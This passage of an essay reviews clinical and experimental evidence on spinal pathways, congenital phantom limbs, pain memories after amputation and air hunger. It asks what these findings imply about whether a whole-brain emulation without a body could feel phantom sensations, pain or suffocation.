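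The thin fibres may account for the difference. Waterman's dorsal horn still receives pain and temperature signals, which still reach his brain. Surgeons have produced roughly the opposite loss in people with severe pain by cutting the spinothalamic tract on one side, which removes pain and temperature sensation while largely sparing touch. *The human spinothalamic tract* reports estimates that 33 to 73% of these patients then develop pain on the other side of the body, and that the original relief fades over a couple of years. Their existing disease may cause some of this, but the operation may also remove inhibition or shift signals to other pathways.

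The loss of pain and temperature fibres therefore seems to matter more than the loss of touch and position sense. But it can't be enough on its own to cause pain, because the multimodal study found damage to both pathways in people with cord injuries whether or not they were in pain. On this evidence, giving an emulation's simulated body touch but not pain or temperature, to spare it suffering, could be a mistake, because a healthy body's ordinary signals of warmth, cold and mild discomfort may help keep these pathways quiet.

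## Phantom limbs in people born without the limb

An amputee's phantom could be a kind of memory, because the limb was there for years and its map persists in the brain. Someone born without a hand has no such memory, so if they feel a phantom hand, the feeling must come from something other than past use of a hand. That source might also exist in a network that never had a body.

### What an innate body schema would be

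The body schema is the model of each body part's size and position that the brain uses to plan movements. According to the innate body-schema hypothesis, at least some of this model develops whether or not the limbs do.

In the strong version of the innate view, people inherit the entire body plan. Hilti and Brugger (2010), in *Incarnation and animation*, quote a 1981 paper by Abramson and Feibel, who held that the basis of phantoms is "encoded in the DNA". Melzack, more moderately, thought that the neuromatrix, his proposed brain-wide network, is basically innate but that sensations and movements reshape it throughout life.

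Hilti and Brugger point out that an innate body schema need not be genetic. Fetuses move a great deal and may feel themselves moving, so a baby could be born with a body schema it learned in the womb. Thumb sucking, for example, begins at about 12 weeks. Some limbs are missing because they stopped forming before the eighth week, but others are lost to damage later in pregnancy, so some people born without a hand may have had one briefly.

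### How often these phantoms occur

In 1836 the physiologist Gabriel Valentin described four people born with an incomplete arm or hand, all of whom felt the missing part, but hardly anyone noticed his report. In 1915 the neurologist Arnold Pick asserted in passing, without citing evidence, that such phantoms don't exist, and later writers repeated this as fact.

The largest group in Hilti and Brugger's table of published cases comes from a 1997 survey by Melzack and colleagues, in which 15 of 76 people born without all or part of a limb (20%) reported a phantom. The survey also included people who had lost a limb before the age of six. *Phantom limb sensations and phantom limb pain in child and adolescent amputees* (Wilkins, McGrath and colleagues, 1998) gives the survey's results as 12% for people born without the limb and 21% for early amputees. These figures fit the 15 out of 76 only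 if both are percentages of the two groups combined, which would mean that about half of the early amputees had phantoms.

Most other surveys found fewer phantoms in people born without the limb, and two found only one case each, in groups of 26 and 27. Hilti and Brugger give an average of 16.1%, excluding single case reports, but the counts in their table give about 14% when those cases are also removed from the number of people with phantoms. Both figures are far below the roughly 80% of amputees who have non-painful phantom sensations.

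The true rate could be higher, because some people may be reluctant to mention feeling a limb they never had, or lower, because people with phantoms may be keener to answer a survey about them. Wilkins and colleagues wrote to 247 families, and only 60 children took part. Of the 14 families who replied but declined, five said their child was born without the limb and had no phantom.

Pain is much rarer than sensation in this group. *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* (Diers, Schredl and colleagues, 2025) reports phantom pain in a large German survey of adults. It rises with age at amputation, as in the Canadian figures for children.

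| When the limb was lost | Phantom sensation (Wilkins and colleagues) | Phantom pain (Wilkins and colleagues) | Phantom pain (Diers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from birth | 2 of 27 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 50 |
| By age 6 | 9 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 16 of 107 |
| Age 7 to 18 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | not given |
| After age 18 | not given | not given | 1,023 of 1,533 |

A survey of 50 people could find no cases even if the true rate were as high as about 7%, so the two surveys don't conflict. Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar (2005) describe painful phantoms as virtually absent in people born without the limb. But *Characteristics of phantom limb pain in U.S. civilians and service members* (2022) found that phantom pain was milder in this group than in amputees but still common. Later surgery might explain some of the disagreement. The 50 people in the German survey had never had a corrective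 operation on the limb, and in a separate group of 25 who had, two reported phantom pain.

The low rate of pain fits the idea that phantom pain starts in injured nerves, since most people born without a limb never had a nerve cut. The early amputees fit it less well, because amputation cuts a toddler's nerves just as it cuts an adult's, yet only 2 of the 35 people who had lost a limb by the age of two reported phantom pain. This may be because any pain had longer to fade, roughly 46 years on average compared with 28 for people who lost a limb as adults, or because young nerves recover differently. But it's also possible that stray signals from a cut nerve are felt as pain in the missing hand only if the brain already has a mature map of the hand, which a copy of an adult brain would have.

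### A woman born without forearms and legs

The best-studied case is A.Z., a woman born without forearms or legs, whom Peter Brugger and colleagues described in 2000. She was 44 when they tested her and had felt phantom forearms and legs, with hands and feet, for as long as she could remember. The hands and feet were more vivid than the forearms and lower legs, and her phantom feet lacked some toes.

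Brugger's group looked for signs of a phantom that would be hard to fake. When they asked A.Z. to fold her phantom arms, she put the left on top. Asked to fold them the other way round, she looked uncomfortable and said it felt extremely awkward, as it does for most people with arms. She also rated how vividly she could feel her phantom hand take up postures shown in drawings. Her ratings matched those of people with hands who imagined the postures, including a very low rating for an anatomically impossible one.

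Another test used an illusion in which two pictures of a hand in different positions flash alternately, and the hand seems to move between them. When the pictures alternate quickly, people with hands see it take the shortest path, even if no real hand could move that way. At slower speeds, they see it take a longer path that a real hand could follow. Funk and colleagues found that the path A.Z. saw changed with speed in the same way. C.L., a journalist born without arms who had never had a phantom, saw the short, impossible path at every speed. With only one person of each kind, the contrast might be chance, but it suggests that a phantom can affect what someone sees as well as what they say they feel.

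A magnetic pulse over the brain area that controls A.Z.'s shoulder muscle made her feel her phantom hand move. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports that similar pulses produced no phantom movement in four people who were born without a limb and had no phantoms. In amputees, such pulses can make the phantom twitch, but A.Z. never reported a twitch and often felt the movement long after the pulse. Her phantom may therefore depend on a different kind of representation from an amputee's, perhaps one she built from what she saw.

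### Explanations that don't need an innate schema

Some of these reports may result from suggestion, especially in studies of children. Some researchers asked children to show how long their missing limb felt, which could easily have taught them what answer the researchers wanted. Valentin's results are harder to explain this way. He pressed on particular nerves in the stump, and his subjects felt tingling in the phantom fingers that those nerves would normally serve, although they couldn't have known which fingers to name. A wish for the missing limb also doesn't easily explain why other people have felt a thumb and a little finger with nothing in between, or why a phantom would hurt. In 1914, however, a doctor reported the case of a 19-year-old woman born without her left forearm and hand who complained of pain in the missing fingers, and attributed her complaint to a wish to be marriageable.

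Many of these phantoms appear late, and only after something happens to the stump. In three of the four cases that Saadah and Melzack described in detail in 1994, the person first felt the limb after a superficial injury to the stump. Two young women in a 1986 report were having acupuncture for unrelated reasons when a needle in the stump region made the arm seem to lengthen suddenly into a normal one with five fingers. The needle could have activated a dormant innate schema, or its signals might have triggered an image the women had learned from years of looking at other people's hands.

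*The Case of the Phantom Phantom Finger* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) and *The woman who grew phantom fingers that she'd never physically had* (Jarrett, 2012) describe R.N., whose case is ambiguous in the same way. She was born with a malformed right hand that had a short thumb and no index finger. After she lost the hand at 18, she felt phantom fingers that she had never had. These could come from a built-in plan of the hand, but she also had a normal left hand to learn from. Some researchers have proposed that signals from an existing limb cross to the other side of the brain and build a weak map of the missing one. That could explain R.N.'s phantom fingers, but not the phantoms of A.Z., who has neither hand.

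Watching other people could account for both. Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, treat it as the main alternative to innate organisation of the cortex. Another woman born without arms and legs wrote that she felt her sister's movements as well as seeing them, as if part of her sister's body were also hers. Brugger's group came to think that A.Z.'s phantoms might have developed in a similar way. But nearly everyone born without a limb spends a lifetime watching people who have one, and most never have a phantom. C.L. had watched other people's hands for 43 years. In two other people born without hands, watching hand actions activated brain areas that plan and carry out mouth and foot movements, so they seem to have related what they saw to the body they had. Defenders of an innate schema must also explain why, if everyone inherits a plan of the body, about six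 in seven of these people don't feel the missing part.

There is less evidence on prostheses. A child who wears an artificial hand might come to feel it as part of the body and keep feeling it when it is off. Not wearing their prosthesis was a common trigger for the two Canadian children with phantom sensations, which fits this idea. But the child with phantom pain said that using the prosthesis brought the pain on. A prosthesis also can't explain Valentin's tingling fingers.

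None of these explanations covers every case. Suggestion and stump movements may explain some of the weaker reports, and watching other people probably contributes to many. An innate component is still plausible, but the phantoms don't establish it.

### Hand maps in people born with one hand

Researchers can use brain scans to look for an innate hand map without relying on reports of phantoms. For *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* (2019), Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues scanned 18 arm amputees, 13 people born with one hand and 12 people with two. Each participant moved, or tried to move, one finger at a time. The researchers measured how much the activity in S1 differed between each pair of fingers, then compared this pattern of differences with the normal one.

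The average correlation with the normal pattern was 0.75 in the amputees, who did not differ measurably from people with two hands, and 0.29 in people born with one hand. In the latter group, the activity for one missing finger was indistinguishable from the activity for another, and the pattern was not consistent between two halves of the same person's data. The amputees' maps didn't depend on vivid phantoms, since the three who now had little or no phantom sensation averaged 0.83.

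Someone who has never had a hand may not know how to try to move its fingers, so Wesselink and colleagues ran a second test with the hand that every participant had. In people with two hands, moving the fingers of one hand also produces a faint finger pattern in the brain area for the other hand. Amputees showed this pattern in the missing hand's area, but in people born with one hand it was weaker, and no clearer than in a part of the visual cortex that has no finger map.

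Both tests therefore count against the strong version of the hypothesis, at least for detailed finger maps in S1. Wesselink and colleagues conclude that early experience may be necessary to create a normal map but not to keep it. They allow that a rudimentary innate map might have formed and then faded for lack of input. None of the 13 people born with one hand had ever felt a phantom, so the sample did not include people like A.Z., who are the most likely to have an innate hand map if anyone does. Putting several such people through the same tests would be the most informative next step.

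*Shaping the developing homunculus* compared brain scans of children aged five to seven with those of adults over 25, all of whom were born with one arm or hand incomplete. The rearrangement extended across the whole body map, was already present in the children and persisted in the adults. So if an innate hand map exists and fades, most of the fading is probably over by age five. Durham University's *Study reveals remarkable adaptability of children's brains to upper limb difference* (2026) attributes the rearrangement to homeostatic plasticity.

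### What follows for a network that never had a body

The never-embodied network (case D) has no genes and did not develop in a womb, so anything innate in it would come from the starting layout and growth rules that its designers chose. If the strong hypothesis is true and the designers copied the rules of human brain development, the network might develop maps of hands and feet without ever receiving a signal from them, and might feel a whole phantom body. There would be no reason to expect a network with some other design to feel human limbs in particular.

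If the body schema is entirely learned, the network should have no phantoms, unless watching others is enough to produce one. In that case, a network that had learned from large amounts of film of people moving might acquire a sense of limbs without having a real or simulated body.

A mixture of the two fits the human evidence best. It predicts at most a crude layout without separate fingers, and phantoms that are rare and incomplete. The phantoms might appear only when some partial signal arrives, as they did with the acupuncture needle. If so, designers who gave the network a rudimentary body late in its development might cause phantoms it hadn't had before.

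Even A.Z. is a weak guide here, because she was born with a trunk, upper arms, a face and a beating heart, and her brain developed with signals from all of them. No human brain has developed without a body, so congenital phantoms show at most that a brain can fill in missing parts of a body it otherwise has. Phantom pain seems even less likely, because most surveys find it in few or none of the people born without a limb, and the network would have no injured nerves.

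A copy of an adult brain would inherit a body map formed by decades of use. In this respect the no-input emulation resembles someone who lost a hand at 40 rather than someone born without one, so the low rates of phantom sensation and pain in people like C.L. don't suggest that it would be spared them. A copy of a toddler's brain might fall somewhere in between. If someone copied the brain of a person born without a hand and gave the copy a complete simulated body, the copy would have a hand but no ordinary finger map, and might at first be unable to tell which finger something had touched.

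## Whether pain before an amputation carries over into the phantom

Many amputees were in pain for months or years before the operation, usually because of diabetes or poor circulation, and some later feel what seems to be the same pain in the phantom. If the brain stores that pain, a scanned copy of an adult brain might inherit it along with the body map.

### What a pain memory is

Here, a pain memory means a phantom pain with the same location and quality as an earlier pain. It hurts, unlike an ordinary memory of a past toothache.

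For *Pain 'memories' in phantom limbs*, Katz and Melzack (1990) interviewed 68 amputees in the Montreal area. One woman had an ulcer on her big toe that her doctor often cleaned and packed. After the amputation, she could still feel the hole in her phantom toe, and it felt as if the doctor were packing it with cotton. A man whose surgeon had once opened his injured leg without an anaesthetic woke at night in a panic, feeling the wound on his missing shin.

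The pain that carried over into the phantom had usually lasted until the amputation, but not always. Katz and Melzack retell the case of a patient whose ulcers around the Achilles tendon had healed before surgeons amputated the leg for an unrelated reason. He had no phantom pain for six years, until an injection into the stump permanently brought back the pain of the ulcers.

A few of these sensations are painless. One young man repeatedly felt the same relief as when an ambulance crew cut off his tight boot. But 49 of the 55 sensory memories that Katz and Melzack recorded were of painful experiences.

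### Looking back and asking beforehand

Of the 68 amputees, 44 said they had been in pain around the time of the amputation, and 25 of those (57%) said at least one of these pains had persisted or returned in the phantom. Katz and Melzack counted only people who were certain that the pains matched in both place and quality. But they had no record of the earlier pain, and someone with an unexplained pain in a missing foot might look for a cause and attribute the pain to an old ulcer.

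Katz and Melzack acknowledged this problem, but replied that people remember the quality of a pain better than its intensity, and that anyone in pain during the interview only had to recognise it as one they had felt before. That recognition still depends on an accurate memory of the earlier pain.

Jensen, Krebs and colleagues (1985), in *Immediate and long-term phantom limb pain in amputees*, interviewed 58 patients the day before surgery. Eight days after the amputation, 36% of patients had phantom pain that matched their earlier pain in both place and quality. At six months and at two years, only 10% did.

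Even these matches may be partly coincidence. At two years, the phantom pain matched the earlier pain in location in 45% of patients and in quality in 35%. If the two were unrelated, about 16% of patients would match on both by chance, but only 10% did. True replicas should make matches on both more common than chance predicts, although the sample is too small to rule out such replicas.

Katz and Melzack thought the 10% was too low. Jensen's team had offered only three broad locations and 14 descriptive words, so a patient could not have reported a splinter under a phantom fingernail. But broad categories also make accidental matches more likely, which weakens this objection. Their other objections are stronger. Seventeen of the 58 patients had no pain on the day before surgery and described earlier pain from memory. Many patients probably had leg cramps from poor circulation, which come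 on with walking and rarely return in a phantom. In Katz and Melzack's own study, only 1 of 21 people with such cramps still felt them in the phantom.

For *The influence of preamputation pain on postamputation stump and phantom pain* (1997), Nikolajsen, Ilkjær and colleagues interviewed 56 patients the day before they lost a leg. Nikolajsen (2012) reports that six months later, 41% said their phantom pain was like the pain they had had before. But these patients' descriptions of their pain before and after surgery were no more alike than those of patients who saw no resemblance. People therefore seem to be poor judges of whether the two pains match, which undermines the 57% figure more than any difference in method does.

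Some phantom pain may still reproduce pain from before the amputation. The more detailed cases are hard to explain as vague resemblances, and Nikolajsen accepts that earlier pain sometimes persists in the phantom. But most amputees who had pain beforehand probably don't have phantom pain that closely matches it.

### Whether the brain stores the pain

Phantom pain can resemble the pain before an amputation without being a memory of it. If diabetes has damaged a nerve along its whole length, amputation removes only the lower part, and the rest could keep producing the same burning pain. Nikolajsen mentions a man who lost a leg at 13 and, at about 57, began to feel typical diabetic nerve pain in the phantom, some months before doctors diagnosed his diabetes. He had never had that pain in the real leg, so he couldn't have been remembering it.

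Katz and Melzack propose that a pain that is intense enough or goes on long enough leaves a lasting pattern in the brain, which part of the original input can later set off. Losing the limb's normal signals might also release the pattern from inhibition. *Psychological Factors Associated with Phantom Limb Pain* gives signals from the stump as one possible trigger, which would fit the case of the man whose ulcer pain returned after an injection.

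One of the cited cases is more relevant to a copy of the brain alone. A patient still felt the pain of an ingrown toenail after a complete break in the spinal cord, which should have blocked signals from the toe. But this is a single old case. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* describes pain memories as changes in both the nerves and the central nervous system, and an emulation would inherit only the changes in the brain.

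### Earlier pain as a risk factor

Pain before an amputation might make phantom pain more likely even if the two feel quite different. In South Africa, Limakatso and colleagues found that amputees with phantom pain were about twice as likely as those without it to have had persistent pain beforehand.

Studies that interviewed patients before surgery suggest that the link between pain before an amputation and phantom pain weakens with time. Jensen's team found it at six months but not at two years, and Nikolajsen's team found it at three months but not at six. But a later study of 57 leg amputees found that worse pain before surgery predicted phantom pain two years afterwards.

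Nikolajsen also describes 40 people who lost arms in Sierra Leone's civil war. About half lost the arm at the moment of injury, and the others had it amputated an average of ten days later, presumably after severe pain. The delay made no difference to whether they developed phantom pain.

Schone and colleagues point out that genes or psychological traits might make some people prone to pain both before and after an amputation. In that case, the earlier pain would predict the later pain without causing it. They also cite a study of 31 people who chose amputation to escape a severe chronic pain condition. The best predictor of pain afterwards was pain beforehand, so amputating a painful limb is an unreliable way to end the pain.

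### Trials of pain relief around surgery

If pain before an amputation causes phantom pain, relieving it before surgery should reduce phantom pain afterwards. In *Phantom limb pain in amputees during the first 12 months*, Bach, Noreng and Tjéllden (1988) gave 11 patients an epidural, an infusion of drugs around the nerve roots in the spine, for 72 hours before surgery. Another 14 received ordinary painkillers. The results were impressive, but the trial assigned patients to treatments by year of birth rather than at random, and left out those whose epidural failed to stop their pain.

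*Randomised trial of epidural bupivacaine and morphine* (Nikolajsen, Ilkjaer and colleagues, 1997) describes a larger, double-blind trial with 60 patients. Half received both drugs by epidural for a median of 18 hours before surgery and during it. The others received saline by epidural and morphine by mouth or injection. Both groups had epidural pain relief afterwards.

In 2011, Karanikolas and colleagues reported a trial of 65 patients with severe leg pain from poor circulation. They compared the hospital's usual treatment, painkillers taken by mouth or injected by a nurse, with four combinations of epidurals and patient-controlled opioids.

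| Trial | Phantom pain at six months, extra pain relief | Phantom pain at six months, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | 0 of 11 | 5 of 14 |
| Nikolajsen and colleagues | 81% | 55% |
| Karanikolas and colleagues | 15 of 52 | 9 of 12 |

Nikolajsen and colleagues concluded that the epidural had no effect, since the groups also had similar levels of pain. Their percentages come from few people. The 82.4% in the epidural group at three months must be 14 of 17 patients, so 12 of the original 29 were already missing from the count.

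### Why the trials conflict

Poor pain relief in the comparison group is part of the answer. *Do We Have the Tools to Prevent Phantom Limb Pain*, an editorial published with the Karanikolas trial, points out that median pain just before surgery was 70 out of 100 in the comparison group and between 0 and 20 in the other groups. Patients who received only opioids through a drip also did well, so the benefit didn't depend on blocking the nerves. The Karanikolas trial suggests that good pain relief is better than poor pain relief, whereas Nikolajsen's trial tested whether an epidural adds anything to morphine.

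This difference also affects the pooled results. Abrishami, Azh and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Preemptive Perioperative Analgesia in Prevention of Chronic Phantom Pain*, combined four epidural trials and found that the odds of phantom pain were 44% lower with an epidural. When they kept only the two trials with a low risk of bias, the reduction was 20% and could easily have been chance. One of those two was the Karanikolas trial, which they regrouped by whether patients received an epidural throughout. This put patients with well-controlled pain in the same group as patients with severe pain, so the analysis can't show whether good pain relief of any kind helps.

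The treatments also acted at different times. Katz, in a commentary on acute pain as a risk factor, distinguishes the pain before an amputation from the signals that cutting tissue produces during it. A general anaesthetic keeps the patient unconscious but doesn't stop those signals from reaching the spinal cord. All of Bach's patients had a spinal or epidural anaesthetic for the operation, so his two groups differed mainly in how much pain they felt beforehand. In Nikolajsen's trial, the groups differed during the operation as well. If signals from the surgery were the main cause of phantom pain, her epidural should have worked. A later review of 150 amputees' records also found that the type of anaesthetic made no difference two years later.

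Nikolajsen's own explanation is that the blocks began too late, after months or years of pain had sensitised the nervous system, and ended too early, while the injured nerves were still firing. In one study, 71 patients received a local anaesthetic beside the cut nerve for a median of 30 days, and only 3% had severe or intolerable phantom pain a year later. That study had no comparison group, and severe phantom pain is uncommon anyway.

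The most direct test of pain relief before surgery is a 2023 trial with 80 patients, which Abrishami and colleagues include. Everyone had a nerve block for five days after the operation, and half also had one for the five days before it. Phantom pain was about equally common in the two groups, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Two other recent trials of nerve blocks, with 90 and 93 patients, found no clear benefit either. A trial with 30 accident victims found a clear benefit from a single injection during surgery, but the researchers did not report how they randomised patients.

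A few days of nerve block probably do little to prevent lasting phantom pain. It is still unknown whether months of good pain relief would do more. The blocks' failure could mean that long-lasting pain had already changed the nervous system, but it could equally mean that the phantom pain came from nerves cut during the operation.

### What a brain scan would preserve

The consequences for emulation are inferences from these studies.

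A structural scan of preserved tissue would record the brain's cells and connections but not which cells were firing. Pain that depends on signals arriving from an ulcer or a damaged nerve would therefore be missing from the scan. If months of pain had strengthened certain connections, the scan would include those connections, and the emulation might be able to feel the pain again.

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in how neurons are connected and how strong those connections are. The question was about ordinary memories, and people in this field have reason to be optimistic about preserving them. But if the brain stores pains in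 the same way, a scan detailed enough to save someone's childhood memories would probably save their pain memories too. Someone would then have to change the emulation deliberately to remove the pain.

Some changes outlast passing activity without altering the wiring. Nikolajsen describes how sustained damage signals chemically alter NMDA receptors, which help make spinal cord neurons more excitable, and how these signals can also change gene activity. A scan of the wiring alone would miss such changes, and an emulation built from it might be less sensitive to pain than the donor was. A scan that also recorded the state of individual molecules would be more faithful and might preserve more of the pain. Either way, a copy of only the brain would lose any sensitisation in the spinal cord itself.

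Scanning someone on a good day would help only if the pain depended on brain activity at the time of the scan. If the man's electric zapper sensation is caused by the connections in his brain, a scan on a quiet day would copy that cause just as well as a scan during an attack.

A donor might also die after a year of severe pain from a tumour in the leg. McKenzie and colleagues report that preservation can legally begin only after a declaration of death, and in the best cases starts within about ten minutes. The emulation would not wake up in the middle of the donor's last pain unless its operators recreated the brain activity of that moment. But a year of pain might have left lasting changes in the brain, and the donor would resemble an amputee whose pain continued until the operation.

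Such a pain might stay dormant until something triggered it. If the trigger is a signal from the limb, the donor's emulation might not feel the tumour pain until its operators connected a simulated leg, even though that leg had no tumour. If the trigger is the loss of normal signals, the emulation would be more likely to hurt without a body, and the simulated leg might relieve the pain. Katz and Melzack's account allows for both triggers.

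Pain in a donor's last few minutes probably matters less to what the emulation would feel than pain in the last few months. In rats, a burn lasting only 15 to 20 seconds, shortly before researchers cut the nerves to the leg, increased the self-injury that some researchers treat as a sign of phantom pain. But those rats lived on, so their nervous systems had time to change, while a brain preserved minutes after a painful heart attack would have had very little. Doctors should relieve a dying donor's pain for the donor's own sake, but the amputation trials give little reason to think that a few days of relief would erase pain the brain had already stored.

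A copy of a healthy adult would probably not feel pain from an old injury, such as an ankle the donor broke at the age of twelve. In Katz and Melzack's study, only 6 of 68 amputees reported a phantom pain that resembled one that had ended before the amputation, and those reports depended on memory. But the case of the man with the healed ulcers suggests that an old pain can occasionally come back.

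## Air hunger and other feelings that arise inside the body

Amputees and people with spinal cord injuries keep their internal organs, but an emulation without a body would have none. Its most urgent problem might be air hunger, which builds up in anyone who holds their breath.

*Air Hunger* (2021), a research review, calls the sensation the most debilitating part of breathlessness in illness. In one comparison it cites, air hunger upset healthy volunteers much more than breathing against resistance as hard as they could until they had to stop.

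### How the feeling arises

The body constantly produces carbon dioxide, which the blood carries to the lungs and the brain. When someone holds their breath, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and sensors in the brainstem respond. *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology* attributes the regulation of air hunger to these sensors, not to the breathing muscles.

The sensors make the brainstem's breathing centres send stronger commands to the breathing muscles. A copy of these commands, called corollary discharge, also travels up to the forebrain, and most researchers think people feel this copy as an urge to breathe. When the lungs expand, stretch receptors inside them send signals up the vagus nerve, and the feeling eases. Nobody knows where in the brain this relief happens.

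Air hunger depends on both the drive to breathe and how much the lungs move. *Air Hunger* describes a volunteer who held their breath as long as possible, then took five breaths of a gas with 7.5% carbon dioxide and very little oxygen. The gas worsened the volunteer's blood oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, but moving the lungs gave enough relief for a second breath hold.

Recordings from cats support this account. When researchers paused the ventilator of a paralysed cat, carbon dioxide and the drive to breathe both rose. Beyond a certain point, cells in the thalamus fired more and more. In another experiment, a midbrain cell fired only when the ventilator stopped. After researchers cut both vagus nerves, the cell fired even while the ventilator inflated the lungs. A no-input emulation would also receive nothing from the vagus. The cats had lost their cortex or more of the brain, so the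 recordings can't show that they felt anything.

### Paralysed volunteers and ventilated patients

Researchers once thought that air hunger came from the breathing muscles, partly because people paralysed with curare, a muscle-blocking drug, could tolerate long breath holds. If that were true, an emulation without muscles would not feel air hunger.

In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) tested the idea by completely paralysing four healthy volunteers without sedating them. A ventilator kept the size and rate of the volunteers' breaths constant while the researchers secretly changed the amount of carbon dioxide in the gas. The researchers measured the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of each breath out, which is close to the pressure in the blood and normally about 40 Torr at rest. The volunteers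 rated their air hunger every 45 seconds.

At a median of 35 Torr, they felt little or no air hunger. At 44 Torr, all four reported severe air hunger, as they had at almost the same level before the paralysis. They said it felt like holding their breath. A second laboratory got the same result, using an inflated cuff to keep the drug out of one arm for the first 20 to 30 minutes so that the subject could signal with a finger.

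Voluntary effort doesn't seem to cause air hunger either. *Air Hunger* describes volunteers who breathed hard on purpose while researchers kept their carbon dioxide normal. Partly paralysing them made breathing feel like much more work, but they felt no air hunger. When high carbon dioxide drove their breathing, the same partial paralysis increased both the feeling of work and air hunger.

Researchers tested which signals relieve air hunger in five tetraplegic people, whose injuries high in the neck left them hardly able to breathe for themselves and with no feeling from the chest wall. They kept carbon dioxide constant at a raised level and changed only the size of the ventilator's breaths. In four of the five, smaller breaths made air hunger much worse. The relieving signals couldn't have come from the chest wall, which leaves the lungs and upper airways as the possible sources.

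Heart-lung transplants cut the nerves to the lungs but leave those to the chest wall intact. Larger breaths relieved air hunger less in transplant patients than in tetraplegic or healthy people. The larger breaths still brought transplant patients some relief, perhaps because the chest wall contributes a little or because some of the lungs' nerves had grown back.

*Self-Control and External Control of Mechanical Ventilation Give Equal Air Hunger Relief* (Bloch-Salisbury et al., 1998) found that a ventilator relieved air hunger as much when someone else set it as when the subject did. A recorded or computer-generated lung signal might therefore be enough to relieve an emulation's air hunger, even if the emulation had no control over its simulated lungs.

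### People who don't feel air hunger

Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome is a genetic disorder in which the brainstem doesn't respond normally to carbon dioxide. It affects roughly 1 in 200,000 births, according to *Early Findings on the Effectiveness of Novel Awakening Stimuli*. Many patients need a ventilator when they sleep. *Does the Supplementary Motor Area Keep Patients with Ondine's Curse Syndrome Breathing* reports that they breathe almost normally while awake, which suggests that the cortex takes over.

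Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, tested five patients aged 8 to 17. The patients felt no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or held their breath for as long as they could, and they held it much longer than other children their age. But all three who exercised hard felt something like shortness of breath, and their breathing increased almost normally.

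These patients felt breathless only when the breathing drive rose, which fits the idea that people feel a copy of that drive. Shea and colleagues point out that the finding would also fit if signals from the carbon dioxide sensors reached the forebrain without passing through the breathing centres, and breathlessness in exercise had a separate cause. The cat recordings favour the first explanation. *Impaired neural structure and function contributing to autonomic symptoms* describes how the syndrome also affects blood pressure, temperature control and emotion, so the missing response to carbon dioxide may not be the only relevant difference.

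The lack of air hunger is dangerous for these patients because they need to breathe, but an emulation doesn't, so it would lose nothing essential if its breathing drive never rose.

### Why an emulation differs from an amputee

The main carbon dioxide sensors are inside the brain, unlike the touch receptors in an amputee's lost foot. An emulation of the whole brain would therefore include them, along with the breathing centres and the forebrain areas that receive a copy of the drive to breathe. This makes Premise 3, that the feeling needs nothing the emulation leaves out, much stronger for air hunger than for phantom limb pain.

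Removing the body doesn't remove the carbon dioxide input to the simulated sensor cells. If the modellers forget to set its value, the cells will still fire at whatever rate the model's equations produce, and the breathing centres will respond as though the blood contained a particular amount of carbon dioxide.

Some sensors are outside the brain, including the carotid bodies, two small organs beside the arteries in the neck that respond strongly to low oxygen. *Physiology of nitrogen* reports that people can hold their breath for much longer after surgeons remove their carotid bodies. But they still regulate their breathing. *Evaluating the Importance of the Carotid Chemoreceptors in Controlling Breathing during Exercise* reviews studies in which carbon dioxide at rest was either unchanged after this surgery or about 5 to 7 Torr higher. A copied brain without carotid bodies might be less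 prone to air hunger, but it could probably still feel it.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that distress runs from 0 to 10. When the lungs are still, it rises by one point for every Torr of carbon dioxide above 36, and the lung signals of normal breathing take away four points. Then

distress = (carbon dioxide − 36) − relief from the lungs,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 10 counted as 10. The numbers are invented, and only the general pattern comes from the experiments.

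The carbon dioxide level in a dying person's blood can rise far above normal once breathing fails. If modellers copied the chemistry of a donor's brain along with its wiring, the emulation might start with that high level and stay there.

| Setting | Carbon dioxide (Torr) | Relief from lungs | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the dying donor's level | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Same level, lung signals added | 70 | 4 | 10 |
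| Corrected to normal | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrected, lung signals added | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Set slightly low, no lung signals | 35 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the emulation would feel as if it were suffocating, and nothing it did could help. A living person either gets air or eventually loses consciousness, because very high carbon dioxide acts like an anaesthetic. An emulation that reproduced the sensors but not the anaesthetic effect could stay awake and feel suffocated indefinitely. Adding lung signals alone wouldn't help much at such a high carbon dioxide level.

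The third row is the most uncertain. People can't keep a normal carbon dioxide level while their lungs are still, because the level rises as soon as they stop breathing. *Air Hunger* notes that testing very low breathing rates at a steady carbon dioxide level would take a machine that removes the gas from the blood. The less people breathe, the less carbon dioxide they can tolerate, so even a normal level might be unpleasant for an emulation that gets no signals from lungs.

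The last row suggests a simple precaution, which is to keep the emulation's simulated carbon dioxide low. In the cat whose ventilator the researchers paused, the thalamic cells increased their firing only after carbon dioxide had risen past a threshold. If people are similar, a low enough level would prevent air hunger even without lung signals. But low carbon dioxide also makes living people dizzy, so a detailed enough emulation might feel dizzy instead.

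The right value may also depend on the donor. *Air Hunger* describes four ventilator patients who were used to a carbon dioxide level of only 27 Torr. Researchers slowly raised it to 41 Torr over one to three days, and the patients' air hunger adapted. For someone used to 27 Torr, a sudden change to the textbook 40 Torr could be distressing. An emulation might also adapt, but only if the model includes whatever causes the adaptation in people, which may partly be the kidneys' slow adjustment of the blood's acidity.

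The crude-body emulation is no better off here than the no-input emulation, because it also has no lungs and someone still has to set its carbon dioxide level.

### Thirst, hunger and a full bladder

*Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness* groups air hunger with thirst, hunger, pain and the need to urinate as primal emotions that arise from the body's basic needs. These feelings depend on sensors in different places, so losing the body would affect them differently.

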